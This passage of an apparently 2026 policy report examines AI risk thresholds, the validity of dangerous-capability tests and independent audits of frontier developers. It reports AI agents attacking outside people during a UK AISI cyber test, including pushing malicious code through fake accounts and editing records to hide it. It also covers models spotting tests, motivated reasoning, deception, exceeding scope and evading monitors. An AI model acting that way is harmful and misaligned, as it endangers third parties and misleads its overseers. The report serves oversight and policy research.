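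AI developers could not easily get similar figures by testing more. To show with 95% confidence that a failure has a probability below p in each run, a developer needs roughly 3/p runs without a failure. Showing that the probability is below one in a million would therefore take about three million runs without a failure. Even if Anthropic had found no failures in its 141,006 runs, it could only have concluded that the rate was below about one in 47,000.

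The formula also assumes that runs are independent and resemble real use. OpenAI's agents shared discoveries, so their runs were not independent. Test awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from real use, can make test runs less like real use.

### Capability thresholds

Most companies therefore avoid probabilities and set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model would pose a severe risk without stronger safeguards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the safety frameworks of 12 companies as they stood in December 2025. Nine contained such thresholds, most often for help with biological weapons, for cyberattacks and for automated AI research. Eight set conditions for halting development. Two companies, xAI and Magic, relied heavily on benchmark scores, which do not measure the probability of harm.

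The biological thresholds look alike until one asks what each company compares its model with:

- **Anthropic** asked whether a model could "significantly help" people with a basic technical background to make and use such a weapon.
- **OpenAI** asked whether it gave novices meaningful help beyond the tools available in 2021.
- **Google DeepMind** looked for additional expected harm on a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI.
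- **Meta** asked whether its model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario.

OpenAI and Meta both measure marginal risk, but OpenAI compares new models with a fixed 2021 baseline, while Meta's baseline changes as competitors release models. Suppose a rival has already released a model that helps novices make a weapon. An equally capable new model would still cross OpenAI's threshold, but Meta could argue that its own version enables nothing unique, since a criminal could use the rival's. If every developer reasoned as Meta's wording allows, each release would make the next easier to justify.

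The UN panel objects that developers set these thresholds themselves, without standard tests or outside verification. California's SB 53 leaves that mostly unchanged. It requires large developers to publish their thresholds and follow their own frameworks, but they still choose the thresholds.

### Acting without a probability

A capability threshold can still be a sound basis for action, depending on what happens when a model reaches it. Suppose safeguards cost c a year and remove a share r of the risk of a harm H. They are worth having if the annual probability of that harm is greater than

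c / (r × H)

In a hypothetical example, safeguards cost a company $50 million a year and halve the risk of a disaster that would cost $100 billion. The break-even probability of the disaster is 0.1% a year. Experts whose estimates ranged from 0.2% to 10% would all approve the safeguards, even though their estimates differed by a factor of 50. If the company instead had to withhold the model, which would remove all of the risk but lose $5 billion a year in benefits, the break-even probability would rise to 5%, and only experts with estimates above that would approve.

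Thresholds are therefore a good way to trigger precautions that sacrifice little, such as closer monitoring or tighter security. They are much weaker grounds for halting development, because that decision depends on the unknown probability. A company or government may still choose to halt because it puts more weight on avoiding a catastrophe than on the lost benefits, but it should defend that choice as a value judgement.

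The summer's incidents also showed that thresholds can take effect too late. Many thresholds apply when a company plans to release a model. But the main model in the Hugging Face break-in was for internal research only, and the harm occurred during a test meant to measure such dangers. OpenAI's framework did call for security controls during the development of highly capable models, so the failure was at least partly in how the framework was carried out.

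How dangerous a model is also depends on more than its abilities. OpenAI's 100-fold difference came from changing the conditions its models worked under, and Anthropic's models reacted differently once they had evidence that a target was real. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI allows for this by letting developers define risk levels partly by what a model tends to do (its "propensities").

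### How far experts disagree

Disagreement among experts limits how far their judgements can fill the gaps. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, AI experts' and skilled forecasters' estimates of the probability of extinction still differed about eightfold after months of argument. Economic forecasts diverge too. The UN panel cites conservative estimates that AI will add less than 1% to productivity over ten years, and intermediate ones that it will raise economic output by 5% to 7%. In one scenario of full automation, output grows about tenfold while wages fall sharply.

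The panel also describes a large structured survey of economists, AI researchers, policy professionals and forecasters with strong records. The median economist expected US productivity to grow by 1.2% a year up to 2030, or by 1.9% to 2.0% a year if AI advanced rapidly. The panel attributes the whole 1.2% to AI in its main text but describes it in a footnote as total productivity growth, which would make AI's share smaller.

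The survey is most useful for showing where the disagreement comes from. Researchers can divide the variance of the forecasts, a measure of their spread, into two parts:

total variance = average variance within scenarios + variance between scenario averages

Experts disagreed mostly about the economic effects of a given amount of AI progress, and less about how fast AI will improve. Better tests of what models can do would therefore settle little of this dispute. Economists would learn more from data on how firms adopt AI and what happens to their workers.

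The panel's report is less informative about disagreements among its members. Members affirmed broad agreement with the report but did not have to endorse every point, and the report does not give the number who dissented on any particular risk.

### Which rules need which knowledge

A credible possibility of harm is enough to justify process rules, such as duties to monitor tests and report serious incidents. OpenAI now monitors the written reasoning of its more capable models whenever they can use tools in training or testing. It found that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI had improved the monitors with hindsight, so they might do worse against a new kind of attack. A government could still require such monitoring without knowing how often agents misbehave.

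To ban sexual deepfakes of real people, lawmakers need evidence that the harm happens and that the law can define it. They do not need to know how many victims there are, because the deepfakes have little legitimate benefit to weigh against the injury to each one. They do need better figures to decide how many investigators to hire. Decisions about spending to help workers also depend on measurement. The American study would support help for young people in exposed occupations, while the Danish one gives little reason for a large programme.

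Rules against rare catastrophes have to be made before the harm happens. For risks whose consequences may be widespread and hard to reverse, the World Internet Conference recommends testing for dangerous capabilities before deployment, setting thresholds in advance and keeping the ability to shut systems down. This approach requires a plausible threat model and a test for the relevant capability, but not an estimate of how likely the harm is.

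A numerical safety limit like those for aircraft would require a risk estimate, and nobody can yet make one for biological weapons or loss of control. If a government adopted such a limit today, developers could appear to meet it by choosing optimistic assumptions, and the regulator would have no data to contradict them.

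## Whether tests of AI models can support a rule

A regulator that wants its own data on a model's dangers has to test the model. A test can show, for example, whether a model can break into a company's network, and regulators need much the same test to check compliance with a rule against dangerous models. A weak test therefore limits both what they know about the risk and how well they can enforce the rule. Ambiguous results are also harder to use in enforcement than in research, because researchers can publish them with all their caveats, while a regulator has to turn them into a decision about a company that usually wants a particular answer.

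### From threat model to threshold

An evaluation for a dangerous capability starts from a threat model. Testers choose a task that stands in for the dangerous act and try to get the AI model's best performance on it, a step known as elicitation. They then score the attempts and compare the score with a threshold. *Incident Report*, which the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published in August 2026, shows how this works for cyberattacks.

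The institute worries that attackers could use AI to break into computer networks. It tests for this with a cyber range, a simulated network in which an AI agent works alone over many steps to find a protected piece of data. To measure the most the agent can do, the institute gave it the open internet access a human attacker would have and switched off the developer's misuse filters. An obvious score is the share of runs in which the agent finds the data.

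Any of these steps can fail. The threat model may leave out the real danger. The institute was looking for ways people could misuse AI, but in July 2026 its agents attacked outsiders on their own initiative. The task may also be faulty. In some of the July runs, an error in the instructions led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge within the rules, so a failure would have revealed little about its skill.

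Poor elicitation makes a model look weaker than it is. In a later test by the institute, Claude Opus 4.8 often ran out of context, the amount of text a model can take in at once, and might have attacked more often if the test had been longer. Scoring can also go wrong. OpenAI's version of ExploitGym would have accepted a stolen answer. Even if scores are accurate, a rule needs a threshold, and setting one requires deciding how much skill is too much.

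These errors mostly make a model's success on a test more informative than its failure. A model that completes a well-designed task without cheating has the ability being tested, but a model that fails may have the ability and have been tested poorly.

### Why results may not carry over to real use

The evaluation gap remains even when testers do everything right, because people use a model for longer, with other tools, and for purposes that no tester thought of. Tests can also make a model look worse than it is in public use, for example when testers remove its filters.

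Another difficulty is that models may recognise when they are being tested. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* reports that researchers from Apollo Research and the MATS training programme gave leading models 1,000 transcripts from 61 datasets and found the models surprisingly good at telling tests from real conversations.

A model's awareness that it may be in a test can bias the result in either direction. If it thinks its surroundings are simulated, it may do things it would not do to a real person, and the test would then overstate the danger. The test could also understate the danger, because a model that realises it is being evaluated may behave unusually well. Evaluators therefore need to know what a model suspected as well as what it did, which the institute had to work out after its own test went wrong.

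### The July incident

On 28 July 2026 the institute's security staff noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. They stopped the tests within about an hour. The tests compared two cyber ranges, using seven models in 122 runs. The institute counted 19 actions by agents against real people or organisations outside the test, spread across ten runs. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs, or 21%.

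In the most serious run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. When someone challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and the institute found no evidence of real-world harm. One agent also left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used its accounts.

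The institute learned about the agents' conduct by accident while measuring their skill. This was possible only because the agents had a real internet connection, which also exposed real people to their actions. The institute has since begun to restrict internet access in its cyber ranges, so future tests should be safer but may be easier for a model to recognise as tests.

### Replaying the attack

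During the incident, Mythos 5 described the people it targeted as "personas" in an exercise. If that was an honest mistake, clearer information should have stopped the model. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this for the institute in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. On long tasks, software periodically condenses an agent's work into a summary, from which the agent continues. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. They let the model continue for up to 50 turns, with a simulator in place of the internet. Separately, they asked it whether an attack would harm anyone.

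After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the scope of the test, but it still attacked in every run with all 16 additions. It mostly stopped when the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, though it still attacked in three of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could be from about 3% to 31%. Even so, an explicit ban worked far better than facts from which the model had to infer one, and the institute had given no such ban in July.

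Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said attacking would harm real people. A test that only asked them about right and wrong would have missed the problem. This matters for rules because asking models questions takes much less work than building long tasks for them.

The models also gave bad reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5, for example, inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though human programmers use such assistants too. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid justification, all of which favoured the conclusion that let the model carry on. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that it comes from training that rewards finishing tasks, though they have little direct evidence about the training.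 Software that monitors a model's reasoning may accept the same invalid justifications.

### Eight models, 100 scenarios

To find out whether Mythos 5 was unusual, Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges and recorded how often each of eight models tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the challenge.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason it gave when it held back |
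|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or out of scope |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

A rule based only on the attack rate would treat Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 alike. But GPT-5.5 mostly held back because an attack looked difficult, so it might attack where an attack would be easier.

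Anthropic's newer models did much better than Mythos 5, but they also suspected much more often that someone was testing their conduct. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of runs. The improvement could come from better training or from greater skill at recognizing tests, and Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell which. Anthropic and the institute disagree on this, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). GPT-6 Astra, by contrast, might be more careful on the real internet than it was in the test, because in 89% of runs it stated that its tool results were fabricated. Its attacks still broke the rules of the challenge, whether or not they were simulated.

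Good results are hard to interpret for the same reason. In other tests, UK AISI found that neither Claude Mythos Preview nor Claude Opus 4.7 spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research, but it could not rule out that they behaved well because they knew it was a test. Anthropic also cautions about comparing models, because its testers search for failures and often tailor a scenario to the model they are working on. Another model may have a lower failure rate only because nobody has found the version of the scenario that makes it fail.

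### Who the model thinks is asking

A model may also react to the identity of the person testing it. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, shows the model the email address on the user's account. *User awareness in frontier models*, an August 2026 paper from the nonprofit AI lab Transluce, used this to study whether Claude treats people differently (Zhong, Raghunathan et al.).

They assembled 280 identities in four equal groups: prominent people in AI, unknown people at the same organisations, celebrities from other fields, and ordinary Americans. Under each identity, they gave Claude about 100 items from each of four tasks: predicting its own conduct in a dilemma, estimating its chance of solving a hard exam question, grading an answer, and responding to a potentially harmful request.

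Claude's confidence that it would act as it had said was 1.4 percentage points lower with prominent AI figures than with ordinary users. Its estimated chance of solving a problem was 1.5 points lower, and its grades were 0.11 points lower on a ten-point scale. These average differences are small, but some individuals had a larger effect. With Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character, Claude's confidence was 5 points lower, and it treated her borderline requests as suspicious 7.3 points less often. It treated requests from the linguist Emily Bender as suspicious 14 points more often. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in, was one of the two people with the largest overall effect. Zhong and colleagues found no sign that anyone had sought special treatment, and think the differences are an accident of training.

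They then presented the user as Askell to 24 models from six families. Of these, 22 reported lower confidence than with ordinary users, and 16 of those drops were statistically significant. Reading the models' reasoning would seldom have revealed the cause. GLM-4.6, an older model, mentioned the user's identity in 64% of its reasoning records, but the latest GPT and Claude models did so in fewer than 3%. Gemini 3.5 Flash was an exception among recent models, at 63%.

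The study is weaker evidence about tests for dangerous capabilities. Zhong and colleagues scaled up the tasks that had shown an effect in a pilot and left out several that had not. Most of the omitted tasks had fairly objective answers. Whether an agent has retrieved a protected file also has an objective answer, so identity may affect scores on such tests less. Claude also did not refuse prominent AI figures less often on average.

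The finding complicates tests of conduct, because testers commonly use invented names and companies and may miss how a model treats real and powerful people. A model may also respond slightly differently to a well-known investigator who works under their own name than to the public. Testers cannot simply subtract the effect, because it varies between models. When Zhong and colleagues repeated the study on GLM-5.2, Askell dropped from first to 45th in the ranking of identities.

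### When an imperfect test is good enough

Whether such flaws rule out a test depends on what a regulator would do without it. Take an invented example in which releasing a dangerous model costs 1,000 and blocking a safe one costs 50. Let p be the share of new models that are dangerous, s the share of dangerous models that the test catches, and t the share of safe models that it passes. A regulator that follows the test can expect to lose, per model,

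p × (1 − s) × 1,000 + (1 − p) × (1 − t) × 50

where the first term comes from dangerous models the test misses and the second from safe models it blocks. Both tests in the table pass 90% of safe models. The good one also catches 90% of dangerous models, and the weak one catches half.

| Policy | Expected loss if 10% of models are dangerous | Expected loss if 1% are dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Block every model | 45 | 49.5 |
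| Release every model | 100 | 10 |
| Follow the good test | 14.5 | 5.95 |
| Follow the weak test | 54.5 | 9.95 |

The good test beats both blanket policies in either column, and it does so whenever between about 0.6% and 31% of models are dangerous. A good test can therefore replace some risk knowledge, because a regulator that has one can manage with only a rough idea of how common dangerous models are.

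Using the weak test is the best policy only if between about 1% and 8% of models are dangerous. If 10% are dangerous, the regulator would do better to block every model than use the weak test. At these costs, it should block any model with more than a 4.8% chance of being dangerous, and a model that has passed the weak test still has a 5.8% chance. A model that has passed the good test has a 1.2% chance.

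The regulator also has to know which test it has. If 10% of models are dangerous and it mistakes the weak test for the good one, it expects to lose 14.5 per model but loses 54.5, which is more than it would lose by blocking every model without a test.

Finding out is difficult, because measuring how many dangerous models a test catches requires a supply of models already known to be dangerous. If testers had ten and caught nine, the 95% confidence interval for the catch rate would run from about 55% to nearly 100%, so the test might be little better than the weak one. Testers can train a model to have an ability and hide it, then see whether their evaluation finds it, but a model that has learned to hide an ability without being taught may be harder to catch. A test that caught 90% of last year's dangerous models may also catch fewer of this year's if each generation of models recognises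 tests more easily.

### The model OpenAI did not release

People who want rules now can reply that imperfect tests already change expensive decisions. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. According to Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, the model had shown high levels of deception and had been willing to go beyond what it was asked to do without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

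OpenAI probably lost a lot by cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, reports that the model was expected to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially in working without human help, which is also the kind of work where exceeding instructions does the most damage.

Kanchwala reports in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* that Jain said the new model had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, which tested whether it stayed within its authorised scope and how it reported its actions. Comparing two models on the same test avoids some of the difficulty of setting an absolute limit, since many of the test's flaws affect both. But it makes the older model the standard, and GPT-6 Astra had tried to deliver malicious code in about a third of the UK institute's scenarios, though with its cyber filters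 off.

The case is good evidence that a developer willing to act can use an imperfect test, but much weaker evidence that a regulator could use the same test against a developer that objected. OpenAI chose the evaluations and the threshold, and it didn't have to convince a court that either was right.

A rule might still use tests that models can recognise. If a model has reason to behave well when it suspects its conduct is being tested, bad behaviour is stronger evidence than good behaviour. A regulator could let a failure block a release, or at least trigger closer scrutiny, without treating a pass as proof of safety. Developers would object that a model may misbehave only because it thinks the situation isn't real. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend counting such behaviour as important evidence anyway, partly because some models also claim to be in a simulation during real use.

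Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, quotes OpenAI as saying it now also requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour "throughout all of training". Testing during training could catch dangerous conduct in models that are never released, including research models like the one that broke into Hugging Face.

### Attempts to make tests more valid

When researchers replay a real incident, as the institute did, most of what the model sees really happened, which is an advantage over an invented scenario. Researchers can also change one piece of information at a time to find out what makes a model stop. With Mythos 5, this let them distinguish what the model could work out from what it did, which they could not do from the original record alone. The method worked less well on a newer model, GPT-6 Astra. Järviniemi and colleagues left it out of the replays because it suspected a simulation too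 often for them to trust the results, and they are now trying to make the simulator more realistic.

The institute has also started to fix simpler faults by checking that agents can solve each task in the intended way and adding monitoring that can block an agent's actions during a test. These changes should prevent some bad tests and some harm to outsiders, but they do little about test awareness.

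Some remedies take little effort. Zhong and colleagues found that asking a model to grade more objectively only reduced the difference between users, while three of four detailed marking schemes removed it. Evaluators who use AI models as graders could adopt such schemes immediately, but they would have to check that theirs works, because the fourth and longest scheme failed.

A more ambitious idea is to watch models in real use. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, argues that evaluators must sample a model's behaviour when it does not detect that it is being watched. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that random samples do not help anyone anticipate problems (Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, reports both views). Steinhardt's objection is serious for a rule on releasing models,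 because the regulator has to decide before there is any public use to sample. Sampling is better suited to checking afterwards whether the test was right, which would give regulators some of the missing evidence about its accuracy. Regulators would need usage records to do this, and developers rarely share them.

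## Whether independent audits can be carried out

Besides usage records, developers keep to themselves which tests they ran but did not report, who objected to a release, and why managers overruled the objection. An auditor with the right access could find this out, but someone who only tests the model could not.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, would have auditors check a developer's claims about safety and security and judge its systems and practices against relevant standards. Both tasks require non-public information. For example, if a developer reported that its model failed a set of hacking tests, an evaluator would run similar tests. An auditor would also check whether the developer left out worse results, whether the safeguards work on the released version, and whether the managers who approved the release followed the company's own rules.

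METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show what an independent audit can add. Anthropic said in its public report of August 2026 that AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR also read a private version, which put the central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public wording was defensible but more reassuring than the private wording, and testing a model could not have revealed the difference.

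METR also disagreed with some of Anthropic's judgements. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covers the February 2026 report, concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that the risk was very low. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, is more positive. It agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but adds that those models may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

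### Why auditors should examine the whole company

Auditors can be right about everything they examine and still give a misleading picture of a company. Brundage and colleagues describe four ways this can happen:

- Auditors examine the main public product and miss a riskier internal model.
- The developer loosens a filter or gives the model a new tool after the audit.
- Parts that are safe separately become dangerous together, for example when software links many harmless-looking steps.
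- The public product is secure, but a thief can copy the model's parameters from a poorly protected store and run it without safeguards.

The Hugging Face break-in is an example of the first mistake, because the main model involved was for internal research. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outside evaluators could not have caught it by testing a finished model shortly before release, as they usually did until recently. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it wants to work inside AI companies, but the facts of the incident support the conclusion.

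### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which differ in how much auditors see and how much they have to take on trust.

| Level | Duration | Access | What auditors can detect | Readiness, as judged in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a model, some internal documents, a few key staff | Glaring faults; they rely heavily on the company's word | Achievable, with early pilots complete |
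| 2. Moderate | Months at least | Some of the model's internal workings, safety documents, logs, staff in several departments | Carelessness, selective reporting, gaps between policy and practice | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
| 3. High | Several years | Everything about every model, and authority to examine any decision | Most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs | Possibly early 2027, with significant investment |
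| 4. Very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks and short-notice inspections by several independent teams | Deliberate deception by a company with large resources | Possibly late 2027, with significant investment |

They recommended the first level as a minimum for all frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They considered the third very difficult at best and the fourth infeasible without new research, partly because auditors would need records of computing use that a company could not falsify. Several of the authors work for organisations that assess AI, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so they have an interest in audits being seen as feasible and worthwhile. They do call their dates for the two upper levels uncertain.

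Audits at the second level depend on sampling, which detects widespread carelessness much more easily than a rare breach. Suppose a developer made 200 safety decisions in a year and broke its own rules in two of them. Auditors who checked 20 decisions at random would have a 19% chance of finding at least one breach. They would have to check 137 to have a 90% chance. A dishonest developer could also leave both decisions off the list it gives the auditors, which is why Brundage and colleagues don't expect audits at this level to uncover sophisticated fraud.

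### Evaluators inside Anthropic

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed that every frontier developer give a team of outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. Amodei called this the key step in verifying any slowdown and committed Anthropic to it without waiting for competitors. In *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, Nolan (2026) reported that evaluators would have the same access as Anthropic's risk teams and could publish without the company's editorial control.

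Anthropic already publishes hundreds of pages about its models. But Brittney Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, highlights Amodei's admission that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician who audits AI companies, told Krywko that Amodei was "extremely naive" about what the job requires. His first concern was that auditors mainly need access to people, and he said that auditors with a million documents get no more done than auditors with none. The proposal largely meets this objection, since embedded evaluators can talk to employees directly.

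But working beside employees may make auditors reluctant to criticise them. Chiodo described auditors who go to Friday drinks with staff until the staff become "almost your friends". Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

Amodei points to a precedent in banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. The precedent only partly applies, because bank supervisors have legal powers, while Anthropic's evaluators have only the access the company allows. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has, and quotes METR's acknowledgement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Having evaluators work in Anthropic's offices would add to the problem of these ties. Brundage and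 colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people who move between auditing and industry, which would help with career incentives but less with friendships.

The sharpest disagreement is over redaction. Anthropic can remove information that is security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary, but Amodei says it cannot remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Chiodo thinks a company that reserves any right to hold things back has "already lost the game in terms of safety". Edwards expects redaction decisions to be political and commercial.

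### What Anthropic removed

METR staff worked at Anthropic from August to October 2026, partly under the new arrangement. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the assessment took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people eleven weeks and drew on about 15 interviews and internal data. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

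METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) begins with a statement that METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers.

METR had secured the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. Readers therefore know that important evidence is missing, which they would not know from an ordinary company report, but they still cannot judge whether that evidence supports the conclusion.

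Redactions were less of a problem in an earlier pilot, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR found that, apart from exceptions noted in the report, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. The difference may come from the subject. The pilot concerned the risk that AI agents inside these companies might act against their developers' intentions, while the later assessment concerned how fast Anthropic can improve its products, which would be valuable to rivals. This explanation fits Edwards's prediction. But helping rivals move faster could also increase the risk, so Anthropic had both commercial and safety reasons for the redactions, and outsiders cannot tell which mattered more.

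METR's assessment resembled a second-level audit in length and access, and it came only a few months later than Brundage and colleagues had thought possible. However, it covered a single question at a cooperative company, so it is weak evidence that auditors could do the same for every major risk or at an unwilling company.

### What laws and bills ask of auditors

News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits. The proposals differ on who would conduct them. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) distinguishes several audit designs, each of which requires something that auditors may not be able to do.

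| Design | What has to be true for it to work |
|---|---|
| Audits of one use of AI, as under New York City's hiring law | Auditors have a suitable measure for that use |
| Private organisations that certify models | Someone has written requirements precise enough to certify against |
| One independent testing body | It can recruit specialists in every major risk |
| Government approval before release, as in the MONITOR Act | Tests before release can identify dangerous models |
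| Evaluators inside companies, as in the SAFE AI Act | Evaluators can remain independent of the people they work with |

The SAFE AI Act would use government evaluators, whom a developer could not dismiss as it could a nonprofit. But the government would have to compete for them with companies that hire most new AI PhDs. For that reason, Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors supervised by the government, which would set minimum standards and punish negligent audits.

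California's SB 53 requires large developers to disclose how far outside evaluators took part in their risk assessments, but it doesn't require them to use any. The state's November recommendations would add independent testing throughout a model's development, which is possible only if auditors can follow the model for months before its release.

The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The EU's voluntary code of practice asks developers to let independent evaluators assess models that pose systemic risk. It makes exceptions for models similar to ones already found safe, and for developers that search for qualified evaluators but find none. The second exception is realistic, but a developer that doesn't want an audit has little reason to search hard.

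Some developers now support a legal duty to undergo audits. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wants any federal law on frontier AI to require testing, auditing and embedded evaluators. So far, companies have made only a voluntary pledge to work with outside auditors or evaluators, in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Anthropic, *An update on independent evaluators*, 2026).

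A legal duty could also backfire. The Center for Democracy and Technology warns that a badly designed scheme could protect AI companies more than the public. This might happen if a company could use a favourable audit as a defence in court. Amodei's second essay says that compliance with AI legislation should not shield a company from liability, a position that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes and endorses in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

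### Who would do the audits

Nobody seems to have published a count of people qualified to audit a frontier developer. The known teams are small, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) puts the METR team at Anthropic at six. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs an expert for every role in the development team, because otherwise nobody can audit that role's work. Six people cannot cover the range of jobs at a frontier developer.

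METR's assessment gives a rough idea of the minimum. Two and a half people for eleven weeks is 27.5 person-weeks. Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, theft or tampering, and social harms such as emotional dependence on AI. One assessment of METR's size for each kind of risk, at each of the 12 companies that had published safety frameworks by December 2025, would take

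27.5 × 4 × 12 = 1,320 person-weeks

a year, or about 29 people working 46 weeks each. The real number would be much higher, since each kind of risk involves many questions and METR answered only one. Even several times that number would be a small profession, but its members would need skills that the developers themselves compete to hire.

Money looks like less of a constraint. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 at the first level and $1 million or more at the second. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announces that Anthropic and Accenture, a consulting firm, each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. At $200 million a year, Anthropic's share would pay for up to 200 second-level audits annually. The source of the money is more troubling than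 the amount, because Accenture's business includes helping clients adopt AI, and it may lose work if it reports that a leading model is unsafe. Anthropic acknowledges that nobody has settled how to fund independent evaluation, what evaluators should see or how they should report.

### Which obstacles a law could remove

Audits are limited partly by missing knowledge. Developers, auditors and governments have not agreed on how safe is safe enough, so even an auditor who measured a risk perfectly could not certify that it was acceptable. Lawmakers cannot set that standard without better evidence. Even without it, auditors can determine whether a company followed its own rules and whether its public statements match its private records, as METR did with Anthropic's report.

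Technique is a harder limit on what auditors can see and prove. OpenMined, a group that builds privacy software, has worked with Anthropic and UK AISI on a way to test a model while protecting the secrets of both sides. According to Brundage and colleagues, the three had tried it only on small systems outside production. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, says evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Legislators can fund research on these techniques but cannot make it succeed by a certain date. In the meantime, auditors can work at a company's offices on its equipment, which protects the company's secrets but makes the auditors depend on the company.

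A law could immediately give auditors the authority they lack. It could give approved auditors the right to see records and interview staff, bar companies from ending an audit because of a bad finding, and require an unredacted report for the regulator even if the public gets a shorter one. It could also stop developers from choosing and paying their own auditors. Brundage and colleagues cite the accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard as warnings about auditors who depend on a few large clients, and auditors of frontier AI would have only a few large clients. A public body could instead assign the auditors and pay them from a levy on developers. Auditing each of the 12 companies once a year would cost $12 million, at $1 million per audit.

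Such a law would still need an agency able to enforce it, which New York's hiring law lacked. Strict independence rules would also shrink the supply of auditors at first, because many people who understand frontier developers have recently worked for one. Legislators could ease this shortage by starting with audits of whether companies keep their own safety commitments, which require fewer specialists than a full assessment of every risk.

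An unwilling company could still obstruct auditors it had to admit, for instance by giving them the million documents Chiodo describes and no one to explain them. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors do what financial auditors already do, and draw an unfavourable conclusion if a company withholds evidence without a good reason. A law could attach consequences to that conclusion, such as a delay to the company's next release, so that the company would gain less by obstructing its auditors.

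## Technical standards and the delay of the EU's AI Act

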